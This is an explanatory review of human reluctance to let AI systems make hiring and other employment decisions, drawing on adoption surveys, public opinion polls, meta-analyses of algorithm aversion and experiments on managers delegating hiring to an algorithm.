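# Human reluctance to let AI systems make hiring and other employment decisions

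## What it means to let an AI system decide who is hired

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to advertise jobs, find candidates, sort applications and hold interviews, and software can now do part of the work at every step of hiring. Deciding which applicant gets the job differs from the rest of this work. The right to make that decision is called decision authority, and delegating the decision means giving it to someone or something else and accepting the result. Companies routinely delegate hiring decisions to recruiters, agencies and team leaders, but many people who accept this object to delegating them to a machine.

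### One vacancy, stage by stage

Suppose a company needs a payroll clerk. The manager begins with a job description, which a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can draft from a few lines of notes. The LLM can also turn the description into a list of requirements for other software to apply later. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that the software may silently convert a preference into a strict requirement at this stage. If the manager wrote that a second language would be nice and the system stores it as a requirement, applicants who speak only one language will later be excluded, even though nobody decided to require a second.

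The next stage is the search for people who have not applied. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes this search at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which keeps a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a model there has compared the text of each job advertisement with the CVs and shown recruiters a list of the best matches. Recruiters may use the list or search by hand, and they choose whom to contact, on average about 23 people per job. The model rejects nobody at this stage, but a person it ranks low may never hear of the job.

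Screening begins once the applications arrive. Software can filter applicants on fixed conditions, such as having a work permit, and then score and rank the rest. The number of applications can be very large. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where one advertisement for a junior software engineer drew 34,493 applications. Recruiters there see a score for how well each résumé matches the job, and they draw up a shortlist without any fixed rule. The characteristic error at this stage is wrongful rejection, which means rejecting a qualified applicant.

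Interviews used to be too expensive to give to anyone but a few finalists. On micro1, an LLM now interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. It works through a list of skills drawn from the job description, starting each with a prepared question and then making up follow-up questions based on the answers. It produces a report with a rating for each skill, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", an overall score from 0 to 100, and a link to the video and transcript, which recruiters mostly don't open. A recruiter reads the report and picks the shortlist. A hiring manager, usually an expert in the field, then interviews the shortlisted applicants and passes or fails them.

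At the offer stage, AI mostly does paperwork. For instance, HRCI's *Empowering the Intelligent Workplace* (2025) presents a chatbot for personnel staff that drafts offer letters.

### Models that learn from past hires, and models that read

Employers use two rather different technologies to make hiring decisions. The older one is a statistical model. To train it, a developer collects past applications and their outcomes, and a program finds which features of an application went with which outcome. The model then uses this pattern to score new applicants.

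What a hiring model predicts depends on the outcome recorded in its training data. A model trained on past hires predicts whom the employer would have hired, not who would have done the job well. Jobindex does not know whether the candidates its recruiters contact get the job, so its model learns from whether they responded positively or negatively to the suggestion. Zhao and Wei add that a missing application in such data is ambiguous, because the person may have been unsuitable or uninterested, or may never have seen the advertisement.

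An LLM can assess applicants without a record of past hires. The employer gives it the job description, the application and an instruction in ordinary language, such as to rate the applicant's payroll experience and cite the evidence. It can also interview the applicant. Aka and colleagues regard this as the real change, since earlier hiring algorithms mostly scored material that recruiters already had, whereas an interview produces new information. LLMs also make distinctive errors. According to Zhao and Wei, a model asked to fill out a thin résumé may add plausible but false biographical details, and a model that extracts data from résumés may return a perfectly formatted record with the wrong contents. Many systems combine the two technologies, using an LLM to work out the requirements and a smaller, cheaper model to rank applicants in bulk.

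The newest products are agents, which can search databases and the web, keep track of a case and choose their next step. Zhao and Wei distinguish how capable a system is from how much say it has over who gets the job. They grade its permissions separately from its abilities, on a scale that runs from observing, through recommending and preparing an action for approval, to carrying the action out. They also record separately who makes the employment decision. In a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that they summarise, a voice agent interviewed applicants by itself, while human recruiters evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire.

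### Three ways to divide the decision

What matters for decision authority, then, is what happens to the system's output. There are three basic arrangements.

- *AI advises*: the system gives a score or recommendation on each applicant, and a person decides on all of them.
- *AI screens*: the system rejects some applicants itself, and a person decides among the rest.
- *AI decides alone*: the system's output takes effect without a person's decision.

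In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) offered job seekers nearly the same three options, worded as "AI suggests, human decides", "AI screens applicants first, human decides" and "AI decides alone". The law makes its own distinctions, which vary from place to place.

Ines, an invented applicant, is one of 200 people applying for a payroll job. The software gives her 64 out of 100, partly because it does not recognise the job title she held when she ran payroll at a much larger firm. The highest score is 91.

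If the AI advises, a recruiter sees her score of 64 and still has to decide whether to hire her. The recruiter may read the application, understand the odd job title and hire her over the candidate who scored 91. A decision against the system's recommendation is called an override.

If the AI screens with a pass mark of 60 and 50 of the 200 applicants reach it, it rejects the other 150 without a person deciding on any of them. Ines passes, so the recruiter can still discover what the software missed. If she had scored 59, the AI would have rejected her and the recruiter would not have read her job title.

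If the AI decides alone, the applicant who scored 91 gets the offer, and Ines is turned down whether she scored 59, 64 or 90.

The AI rejects the 150 people below the pass mark whether it only screens applicants or makes the whole decision alone. If an employer uses AI screening and says that a human makes the final decision, that is true only for the applicants who pass the screening.

### Formal and real authority

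Even when the AI only advises, it is unclear how much the person really decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole, writing about bosses and subordinates, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the matter does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly and risk a worse result. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

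Their model puts this in numbers. The boss learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, his favourite goes through, and it is worth on average a fraction α of *B* to her. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of informing herself, is

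*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*.

Suppose the boss has the formal right to decide every case but has time to look properly into one in five (*E* = 0.2), while the subordinate is informed in nine out of ten (*e* = 0.9). The boss's own judgment then settles 20% of cases and the subordinate's settles 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

Most of this carries over to hiring, with a recruiter as the boss and a scoring system as the subordinate. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, a scoring system has no interests of its own and doesn't need to be motivated to make an effort, but α can still represent how closely what the software scores matches what the employer wants. Overload, which Aghion and Tirole list among the causes of lost control, is easy to find in hiring. In one of the micro1 experiments, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates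 to review, few enough to look at each in detail. In the other, recruiters received thousands of applications, and Aka and colleagues considered some rule of thumb unavoidable, such as focusing on candidates who had passed the AI interview. An AI system that is officially there to advise then comes close to screening candidates, and recruiters may not notice the shift. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study, deals with recruiters' misperceptions of their own agency when they use generative AI.

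### How many employers use AI, and for which decisions

The most widely cited US figures come from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional association for personnel staff. SHRM reports that 26% of organisations used AI in human resources (HR) tasks in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Its latest survey, *The State of AI in HR 2026*, conducted in December 2025, found that 39% used AI in HR as a whole and 27% used it in recruiting. The 27% is probably the best current figure for hiring in the US. The drop from 43% to 39% does not show that use has fallen, because SHRM asked the question differently and did not weight either sample to match the population of employers. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% use AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. An applicant to a large company is therefore much more likely to encounter such a system than the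 average across employers suggests.

"Using AI in recruiting" can also describe very limited uses. Among the recruiting uses in the 2025 survey, writing job descriptions was the most common, at 66%, ahead of screening résumés at 44% and searching for candidates at 32%. Much higher adoption figures tend to come from broader questions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of executives in the US, Britain and Germany in which over 90% of those with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants, which would include using a simple keyword filter.

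Besides hiring, the employment decisions at issue include promotion, pay, appraisal (the regular assessment of an employee's work) and dismissal. The best recent evidence on how employers use AI across these decisions is from Singapore, where the national employers' federation polled 1,000 employers in June and July 2026. *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so for recruitment* (Salim, 2026) reports that 740 of them used AI somewhere in HR. Of those 740, 49% used it for recruitment, 45% for managing performance, 26% for pay and 15% for employees' exits, which include resignations as well as dismissals.

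The federation also asked who makes the final decision. Employers described nearly 3,000 uses of AI, and 85% of these required a person to confirm or sign off the result. Where AI acted without this approval, the task was mostly routine or high-volume, such as résumé screening or skills assessment. So AI seems rarely to make hiring decisions alone in Singapore, though using it for screening is an established practice. The 85% figure measures formal authority, not how long the person spends on each file before signing.

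### Aversion, appreciation and whose reluctance it is

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as good. Wang and colleagues credit Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) with the finding that people abandon an algorithm once they see it err, so a system can lose its users even if it performs well.

Under this definition, rejecting an algorithm counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm performs better than the human judge. If a sales director's own hires work out 60 times in 100, and she turns down software whose choices work out 50 times in 100, she is not averse in this sense, however hostile she is to the software, because she is keeping the better judge. If the software's choices worked out 70 times in 100, the same refusal would be algorithm aversion, even if she sincerely believed the software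 was worse. The definition depends on how good the algorithm is, not on how good she thinks it is, so her mistaken belief would explain the aversion but not rule it out.

We can call someone averse to AI decisions only if we know how well both the AI system and the human decide. That is hard to know in hiring, because an employer sees how the people it hired turn out but almost never learns how those it rejected would have done. "Reluctance" is a safer word because it covers any preference for a human decision, justified or not.

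Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's judgment more weight than the same judgment from a human. A researcher can test for it by showing two groups identical advice, telling one that it came from a computer and the other that it came from a person, and comparing how far each group follows it. A person can show appreciation for a bad algorithm, because the definition doesn't depend on the algorithm's quality. Appreciation can also coexist with aversion. The sales director might trust a score from software more than the same score from a colleague and still refuse to let the software send the offer.

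A manager may be reluctant to delegate hiring to an AI system because she would give up a power she now holds and may still have to answer for the result. The person being judged never had that power, and wants to know who will use it and what they can do about a rejection. An onlooker, such as a member of the public answering a poll, has no stake in the vacancy. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to choose between systems that would judge them personally, because people react differently when a decision is about them than when they are observers. The main evidence from comparable experiments had come from people considering decisions about others.

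A manager and an applicant may disagree about whether an algorithm is "at least as good". If an employer raises the pass mark for the payroll job from 60 to 80, the manager may see fewer bad hires, but Ines, who scored 64 and can do the job, is wrongly rejected.

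## How reluctant people are, and to what

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation, polled 11,004 US adults in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, so the results can stand for US adults in general. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 71% opposed AI making the final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. Fewer, 41%, opposed AI reviewing job applications, while 28% favoured it and 30% were not sure.

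Among the same respondents, opposition was 30 points higher to AI making the decision than to AI reading the applications. But Pew did not say whether the AI would advise or screen, and some of the 28% might have answered differently if the question had mentioned rejection.

Fifty-five percent opposed employers using AI's analysis of a worker's performance to decide whether to fire that person, and 14% favoured it. For promotion, the figures were 47% and 22%. The lower opposition than the 71% for hiring doesn't show that people would mind less if AI made the decision to fire them, because the questions described different roles for AI. In the hiring question AI made the decision, whereas in the other two it supplied information and the employer decided.

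People were warier when they imagined themselves as the applicant, with 66% saying they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to *help* make hiring decisions. Part of the increase from 41% probably comes from undecided people picking a side, since almost everyone answered this question.

Few people who would not apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring gave biased software as their reason. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023) sorts the explanations that respondents gave in their own words. Of those who would not apply, 44% said that AI would miss the human side of an applicant or that they preferred dealing with a person. Another 10% mentioned flawed design, such as too much focus on keywords, and 3% mentioned design flaws that lead to bias. Among all respondents, 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same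 way, and 15% thought it would be worse. But only 17% thought AI would be better at seeing potential in someone who doesn't quite fit the job description, while 44% thought it would be worse.

### Wider use, same reluctance

In 2022, 61% of Americans had heard nothing about AI in hiring. Of these, 71% would not apply to an employer that used it, compared with 52% of those who had heard a lot. This difference suggested that reluctance might fade as people got used to AI.

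Wider use of AI has not so far made most Americans willing to let it make final hiring decisions. The best current figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a university project that surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on hiring without human supervision, and 34% would let it assist. The survey also covered loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Across the five decisions, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all.

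The monitor recruits people online without random sampling and then reweights them, which is a weaker method than Pew's. Its wording also differs, so 7% in 2022 and under 10% in 2026 do not make a precise trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it repeats questions from 2023. Fewer Americans now say that AI does worse than people at driving a car or giving financial or medical advice, but the share who say so about hiring recommendations has hardly changed. The difference Pew found between people who had heard about AI in hiring and those who had not may therefore be due more to who had heard about it, disproportionately graduates, than to any effect of hearing about it.

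### What applicants and recruiters tell the firms that survey them

Companies that sell hiring software or staffing services pay for many of the surveys of applicants and recruiters. Software firms would like to find that applicants accept AI when employers use it well, and staffing agencies would like to find that people want to deal with other people. Their results tend to match those preferences, so the details are safer to rely on than the headlines.

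Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 1,200 Americans for *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). Only 19% of job seekers wanted less AI in hiring, but 46% wanted the option to ask for a human interview, and 38% wanted to know that a person reviews the AI's evaluation before any decision. In a later Greenhouse survey of 2,832 job seekers in the US, Britain, Ireland, Australia and Germany, 52% wanted the law to require human review before a rejection, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026).

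*'Not a chatbot': People want people in charge of hiring* (Tilo, 2026) describes a poll by the staffing firm Staffmark of more than 3,000 workers. 70% preferred a human-led process for the stage between application and interview, compared with 53% for searching and applying for jobs. The only other option was "tech-led", so respondents could not choose a process in which AI advises and a person decides.

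Recruiters and managers are more favourable than job seekers, though not by as much as the most quoted comparison suggests. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) compares the 70% of US hiring managers who say that AI helps them make faster and better decisions with the 8% of job seekers who believe it makes hiring fairer. A manager could think AI improves decisions in this way and still doubt that it makes hiring fairer. Half of the recruiters surveyed said AI had improved hiring overall, but only 21% were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates, and 25% had no confidence in their systems at all. Allwork.Space's *AI Now Sits on Both Sides of Hiring, Global Survey Finds* (2026) reports similarly mixed answers from hiring managers surveyed by HireVue, which sells AI interviewing. Of these managers, 77% use AI regularly and about 41% fully trust it.

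Managers' trust also depends on the task. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* that 67% of the more than 500 HR professionals surveyed by the software firm BambooHR would trust AI to conduct an interview on its own. Conducting an interview is different from deciding whether to hire the applicant, however, and eight in ten of them had noticed bias or other problems in the LLMs they work with.

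Managers seem about as reluctant as workers to let AI judge people. *Canadians prefer human judgment over AI for high-stakes HR decisions* (Wilson, 2026) reports a poll of 504 Canadian hiring managers and 502 other adults, conducted for Express Employment Professionals, another staffing firm. Among the managers, 70% wanted people to decide who gets laid off, and 65% wanted people to review applications and choose whom to interview. Among employed job seekers, 67% wanted people to decide on layoffs. The similar figures for layoffs suggest that reluctance isn't limited to those who stand to lose their jobs.

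### The average size of the aversion in experiments

Polls count how many people object, but not how strongly. Experiments that compare one group's reactions to AI with another group's reactions to a person can measure strength as well. A meta-analysis combines many such experiments, and to do so it needs a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

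*d* = (average for AI − average for human) / standard deviation.

Suppose applicants rate the fairness of a hiring procedure from 1 to 7. The average rating is 4.8 among those told that a person decides and 4.5 among those told that AI decides, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Then *d* is −0.3 / 1.4, or about −0.21. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the AI group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people were indifferent.

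In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average effect of −0.21 across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades. The aversion came close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of competence. It was smaller in more realistic studies, and weaker in business and management than in areas such as transport and public safety. These results suggest a mild and shrinking dislike, which is hard to reconcile with 71% opposition. But the average covers consumers' reactions to many kinds of AI, including robots, and is weak evidence about any single use.

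Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain why results differ so much from one use to another. They collected more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and had coders rate how capable people think AI is at each task compared with humans, and how far the task calls for treating the person as an individual. They predicted that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment, and are averse to it otherwise. The table shows the results with tasks split at the median of each rating.

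| Capability of AI | Need for personal treatment | Average *d* | Range expected for 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +0.20 | −0.26 to +0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to +0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to +0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to +0.46 |

The prediction holds on average, but the ranges are wide, and some settings should show aversion even in the first row. A simpler theory, that people accept AI for analytical tasks, did worse. When Qin and colleagues replaced capability with how much logical reasoning a task involves, even analytical tasks with little need for personal treatment scored −0.20.

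The account is awkward to apply to hiring, because the same task can belong in different rows for different people. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who regards ranking résumés as impersonal work that AI does better, while the applicants regard their applications as very personal. The recruiter with 200 applications for the payroll job uses a score of 64 to sort them, but Ines sees it as a judgment on her career. Pew's respondents took a view like hers when they complained about the missing human side.

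The analysis has two limitations. Coders made the ratings, not the people in the experiments, so the pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that these two considerations drove anyone's choice. The analysis also includes no articles from after 2022, so it leaves out nearly all experience with LLMs.

### Accepting advice, keeping the decision

Pew's and Rutgers's respondents distinguished between AI that helps and AI that decides. Experimenters had encountered the same distinction earlier, in seemingly contradictory findings that people both reject algorithms and trust them too much. Some found algorithm aversion, others found algorithm appreciation, and others found automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation when the available information shows it to be wrong.

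Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments in fields ranging from economics to aeronautics. They proposed sorting the experiments by who holds decision authority, which would reconcile findings that people accept machines with findings that they resist them. People tend to accept a machine's support when they keep the authority to decide, and sometimes rely on it too heavily. They resist when the machine would take over, being "averse to fully ceding their decision authority".

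Chugunova and Sele put this forward partly as a hypothesis for others to test, since the experiments they compared also differed in task, participants and payment. Li, Lai and Wang (2025) came closer to testing it in *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people, with an average *d* of −0.15. They recorded whether the AI in each result gave non-binding advice or acted itself, along with 21 other features of the study. With the other features held constant, acceptance was 0.335 lower when the AI acted than when it advised, a difference more than twice the size of the average aversion.

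Acceptance also fell by 0.204 when the task involved a moral judgment, which Li and colleagues say includes hiring, and by 0.228 when it involved sensitive personal data. It rose by 0.475 when people thought the AI was more capable than humans. It did not detectably change with how much users took part in the process or oversaw it, so letting people supply information or watch may not be enough if the AI still acts by itself. These are comparisons between studies, and an unrecorded difference could explain some of the results, but they agree with the polls.

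### Does more at stake mean more aversion?

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues found that people were more likely to reject a more accurate algorithm when a mistake would be serious, even though accuracy matters most then. They asked 143 German students to play a businessperson choosing between an algorithm and human experts to carry out a service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and they earned €4 for a success. Choosing the experts therefore cost them 40 cents on average, and it counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense because the algorithm was indisputably the better option.

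Each student saw one of six services. Three could do serious harm if they went wrong: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. In the serious cases, 49.3% of students chose the human experts, compared with 29.2% in the trivial ones. The students had also rated how serious their case was from 0 to 10, and each extra point lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 7.3 points.

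Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the serious services differ from the trivial ones in more than their consequences. The serious ones also raise moral questions, and people are less used to a computer driving a car than to one forecasting the weather. None of the six services involved employment. Filiz and colleagues also cite a contrary experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied how much an algorithm's error harmed the person affected, for example by wrongly denying them a job contract, and found no effect. It is therefore plausible that people resist algorithms more in hiring than in recipe selection because more depends on the decision, but there is much less reason to think they resist more when the vacancy is senior than when it is junior.

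Many people want a human involved even when they are told to assume the AI is accurate. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate at reading them. Only 3% wanted AI alone, while 81% wanted AI and a human together.

### Why answers and behaviour diverge

An applicant can tell a pollster that she would avoid an employer without losing anything, but she may miss out on a job if she actually does so. One of Pew's respondents, a woman in her 20s who would apply despite the employer's use of AI, said, "It's not like I have much of a choice."

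Greenhouse's results vary considerably with the question asked. In its US survey, 38% said they had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview. In its later survey of five markets, only 10% of job seekers said they would withdraw if no human conversation were available at first, while 27% would take the AI interview and 36% would prefer to submit only a written application. The surveys differ in their samples and in the alternatives they presented. Some people who recall leaving in protest may also have left partly because they had lost interest in the job. Many applicants have chosen an AI interviewer when an employer offered them one.

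People's behaviour can also show more reluctance than their opinions would suggest. Chugunova and Sele describe a field experiment in which chatbots made sales calls for financial services. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbots sold about as much as experienced salespeople. When customers learned this before the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Those customers later described the chatbots as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though the recorded calls showed no difference in performance. They could hang up without losing anything, which a job applicant usually cannot do.

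The meta-analyses don't settle whether acceptance is usually higher in attitudes or in behaviour. Li and colleagues found acceptance 0.266 lower for behaviour after controlling for other features, but a plain comparison of the two averages showed no significant difference. They counted stated intentions as behaviour, and only 7 of their 287 results come from real-world settings. Acceptance was 0.360 higher when participants could earn extra for good performance, which gave them a reason to set aside any dislike.

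Poll answers are therefore better evidence of the rules people would support, such as a ban on rejection without human review, than of where they will apply. Behaviour shows what people put up with given their alternatives, and sitting through an AI interview does not mean an applicant agrees that AI should decide. Experiments like that of Wang and colleagues, who had job seekers choose between whole hiring procedures, fall between polls and behaviour because participants must give up one thing to get another.

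The same caution applies to managers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) is a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by a firm that sells résumé services. According to WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of them said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person has reviewed them. The same percentage of the Canadian managers wanted people to make this selection. Because the two groups come from different countries, these figures can't show how many managers want people to make the selection but let AI reject applicants. But a manager who would never let software pick the new payroll clerk may well let it turn down 150 of the 200 applicants without thinking of that as giving up a decision.

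## Why managers keep the choice for themselves

A manager may refuse to let software choose the new payroll clerk for any of three reasons. She may distrust the software and underestimate how well it picks people. She may overestimate how well she picks people herself. Or she may value deciding for its own sake, and keep the choice even though she knows the software would do better. An observer who sees only her refusal can't tell which reason she has.

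One comparison contains all three. Let *p* be the chance she gives herself of picking the better of two applicants, *q* the chance she gives the software, *V* what the better hire is worth to her, and *d* what she would give up just to be the one who decides. She keeps the decision if

*p* × *V* + *d* > *q* × *V*.

Distrust means that her *q* is too low, overconfidence means that her *p* is too high, and a value placed on deciding means that *d* is above zero. Her refusal reveals only that the left side is larger. To find out why, an experimenter has to change one term while holding the others still, or measure it separately. The three reasons lead to different behaviour in other situations:

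| Reason for refusing | Would she delegate to a capable colleague? | What would change her mind? | Would she pay to choose between options she likes equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the machine | Yes | Proof that the machine is accurate | No |
| Overconfidence | Only if she rates the colleague above herself | Her own track record | No |
| Value placed on deciding | Only if the gain is large enough | A larger gain from delegating | Yes |

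A manager may also fear blame for what the software does, but that fear has little influence in the experiments below, where participants have no boss to answer to.

### Seeing the machine make a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) made distrust the best-known explanation. Participants forecast outcomes such as the success of MBA students and the number of air passengers in each US state. They could tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or to a human's, which in some experiments were their own. Those who had first seen the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants who had seen no results mostly chose the algorithm, so the reluctance was a reaction to error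 rather than a general dislike of algorithms.

The same researchers then ran the experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result. Sele and Chugunova later found a similar rise in use in *Putting a human in the loop*, but accuracy fell in their experiment.

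Letting people adjust an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it, but this doesn't show that distrust caused their reluctance. People who distrust the algorithm would welcome the change because they could correct its worst errors. Overconfident people would welcome it because they expect to improve on the algorithm, and people who value deciding would welcome it because they keep some say.

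Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. Yet they noted that the idea of algorithm aversion was by then so familiar that business magazines advised leaders on how to overcome it. Companies selling algorithmic advice often tried hard to present it as human work.

Other researchers looked for the 2015 pattern and did not find it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reviews several mixed or null results. In one of the experiments, young adults repeatedly chose whether a human fund manager or an algorithm would invest for them. They cared mainly about returns, and after a mistake they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the fund manager.

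Antoniou also separates two attitudes that the word "distrust" can cover. People may believe that algorithms are less able than humans, or they may dislike relying on algorithms even when the two are equally able. Better information about quality should weaken the effect of the belief but not the dislike. To test this, Antoniou asked participants to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and told them that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Some questions were objective and others left more room for opinion. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, and Antoniou saw no sign in the data that the two attitudes had cancelled each other out. However, participants who mark an answer concede much less than managers who give up a decision, so the result is evidence about distrust but not much evidence about control.

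The 2015 experiments therefore show what can happen when people watch a forecasting formula fail, but later evidence doesn't support treating it as a general law. People do seem to rely on an algorithm less when they don't know how accurate it is. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied how much people earned by ceding control to an algorithm, and told some of them how well it performed. That information made people more willing to rely on it, but Antoniou notes that they still used it less than they should have.

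### A hiring experiment with managers and workers

None of this evidence is about hiring. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) built a small labour market to study the refusal directly in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, a working paper whose final version appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026. They used the online platform Prolific to recruit 744 people in the US as workers and 754 as managers.

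The workers spent two minutes on each of three tasks. One had 12 visual reasoning puzzles, and another had 12 grids in which they counted zeros. The last, the "job task", mixed seven puzzles with five grids. In effect, the scores on the other two tasks were the worker's application, and the score on the job task was their performance in the job.

Each manager first studied the records of 20 workers, including their gender and all three scores, so she could learn what predicts a good job score. She then went through 20 pairs of workers and chose one from each, seeing only their gender and their scores on the two separate tasks. The researchers paired workers who had similar scores. The manager earned £2 if, in one randomly drawn pair, she had picked the worker who did better in the job task. She also guessed how many of her 20 choices were right, and earned a little extra if the guess was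 close.

The researchers waited until then to ask whether she wanted to delegate. If she did, her £2 would depend on the algorithm's choice in a randomly drawn pair instead of her own. She knew that the algorithm used the same three facts about each worker and had learned from the results of at least 200 workers, but she didn't know how often it was right. She had to either choose without its advice or let it decide alone.

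The algorithm was a single equation:

predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzles + 0.39 × grids − 0.34 if the worker is a man + 2.6.

The equation makes a deduction for men because women did better in the job task than men with the same earlier scores. A woman who solved 4 puzzles and 6 grids gets 6.26, while a man who solved 5 puzzles and 6 grids gets 6.25, so the algorithm hires her even though he solved one more puzzle.

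The algorithm picked the better worker in 67% of pairs and the managers in 56%, where guessing would succeed about half the time. Managers had noticed that women tended to do better, but they gave this too little weight. Women made up 63% of the better workers in the pairs but only 56% of the people the managers hired. The algorithm hired too many women, at 85%, but was still right more often than the managers.

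Only 34% of managers delegated to the algorithm. Refusing cost them an average of £0.22, because the algorithm was 11 percentage points more accurate and the prize was £2. This was a small sum, but noticeable to participants who earned an average of £3.10 for the whole session. Some managers chose better than the algorithm and were right to refuse. But when Dargnies and colleagues took each manager's own record into account, they found that only about a third had made the choice that paid better.

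Two further groups of managers received extra information before deciding whether to delegate:

| What managers learned first | Share who delegated | Share who made the better-paying choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| How many of their own 20 choices were right | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| The algorithm's equation | 32.2% | 36.3% |

Explaining the algorithm made almost no difference, which suggests that transparency alone may not make managers accept hiring software. The result is weaker evidence against distrust than it seems, though, because the equation doesn't show how often the algorithm is right. Dargnies and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have found the equation hard to understand, and that others may have thought anything so simple couldn't work well.

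The workers instead chose whether a manager or the algorithm would do the hiring, and they earned an extra 50p if they were hired in a randomly drawn pair. In the basic version, 47% chose the algorithm. When workers could see the equation, 51% chose it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the algorithm ignored gender and the workers knew it, 59% chose it.

Self-interest explains part of the workers' behaviour. They were more likely to choose the algorithm if they thought it favoured their own sex more than managers did. Workers who rated their own performance highly also tended to choose it. But when choosing between the algorithm and a manager, only half picked whichever was more likely to hire them. On average, workers expected managers to hire more men than women, but managers actually hired more women.

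Dargnies and colleagues describe the 53% of workers who preferred a manager as algorithm-averse, but in a group of roughly 250, a split of 53% to 47% is too close to even to show much aversion. The workers had no hiring decision to give up and were only choosing whether a manager or the algorithm would judge them, so neither overconfidence as a recruiter nor a liking for making decisions could explain their choice. If people simply distrusted hiring algorithms, the workers should have rejected this one about as often as the managers, two thirds of whom did. The comparison is imperfect because workers wanted to be hired and managers wanted to hire the best person, but it suggests that much of the managers' refusal had to do with the decision being theirs.

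### How much overconfidence explains

Dargnies and colleagues attribute the managers' refusal to overconfidence, and there is good evidence that it plays a part. Giving managers feedback on their own record raised delegation by almost 16 percentage points, and the feedback was the only difference between them and the basic group. Among managers without feedback, the probability of delegating was 1.8 points lower for each correct hire by which they overestimated their score. Among those who received feedback, this link disappeared and even reversed.

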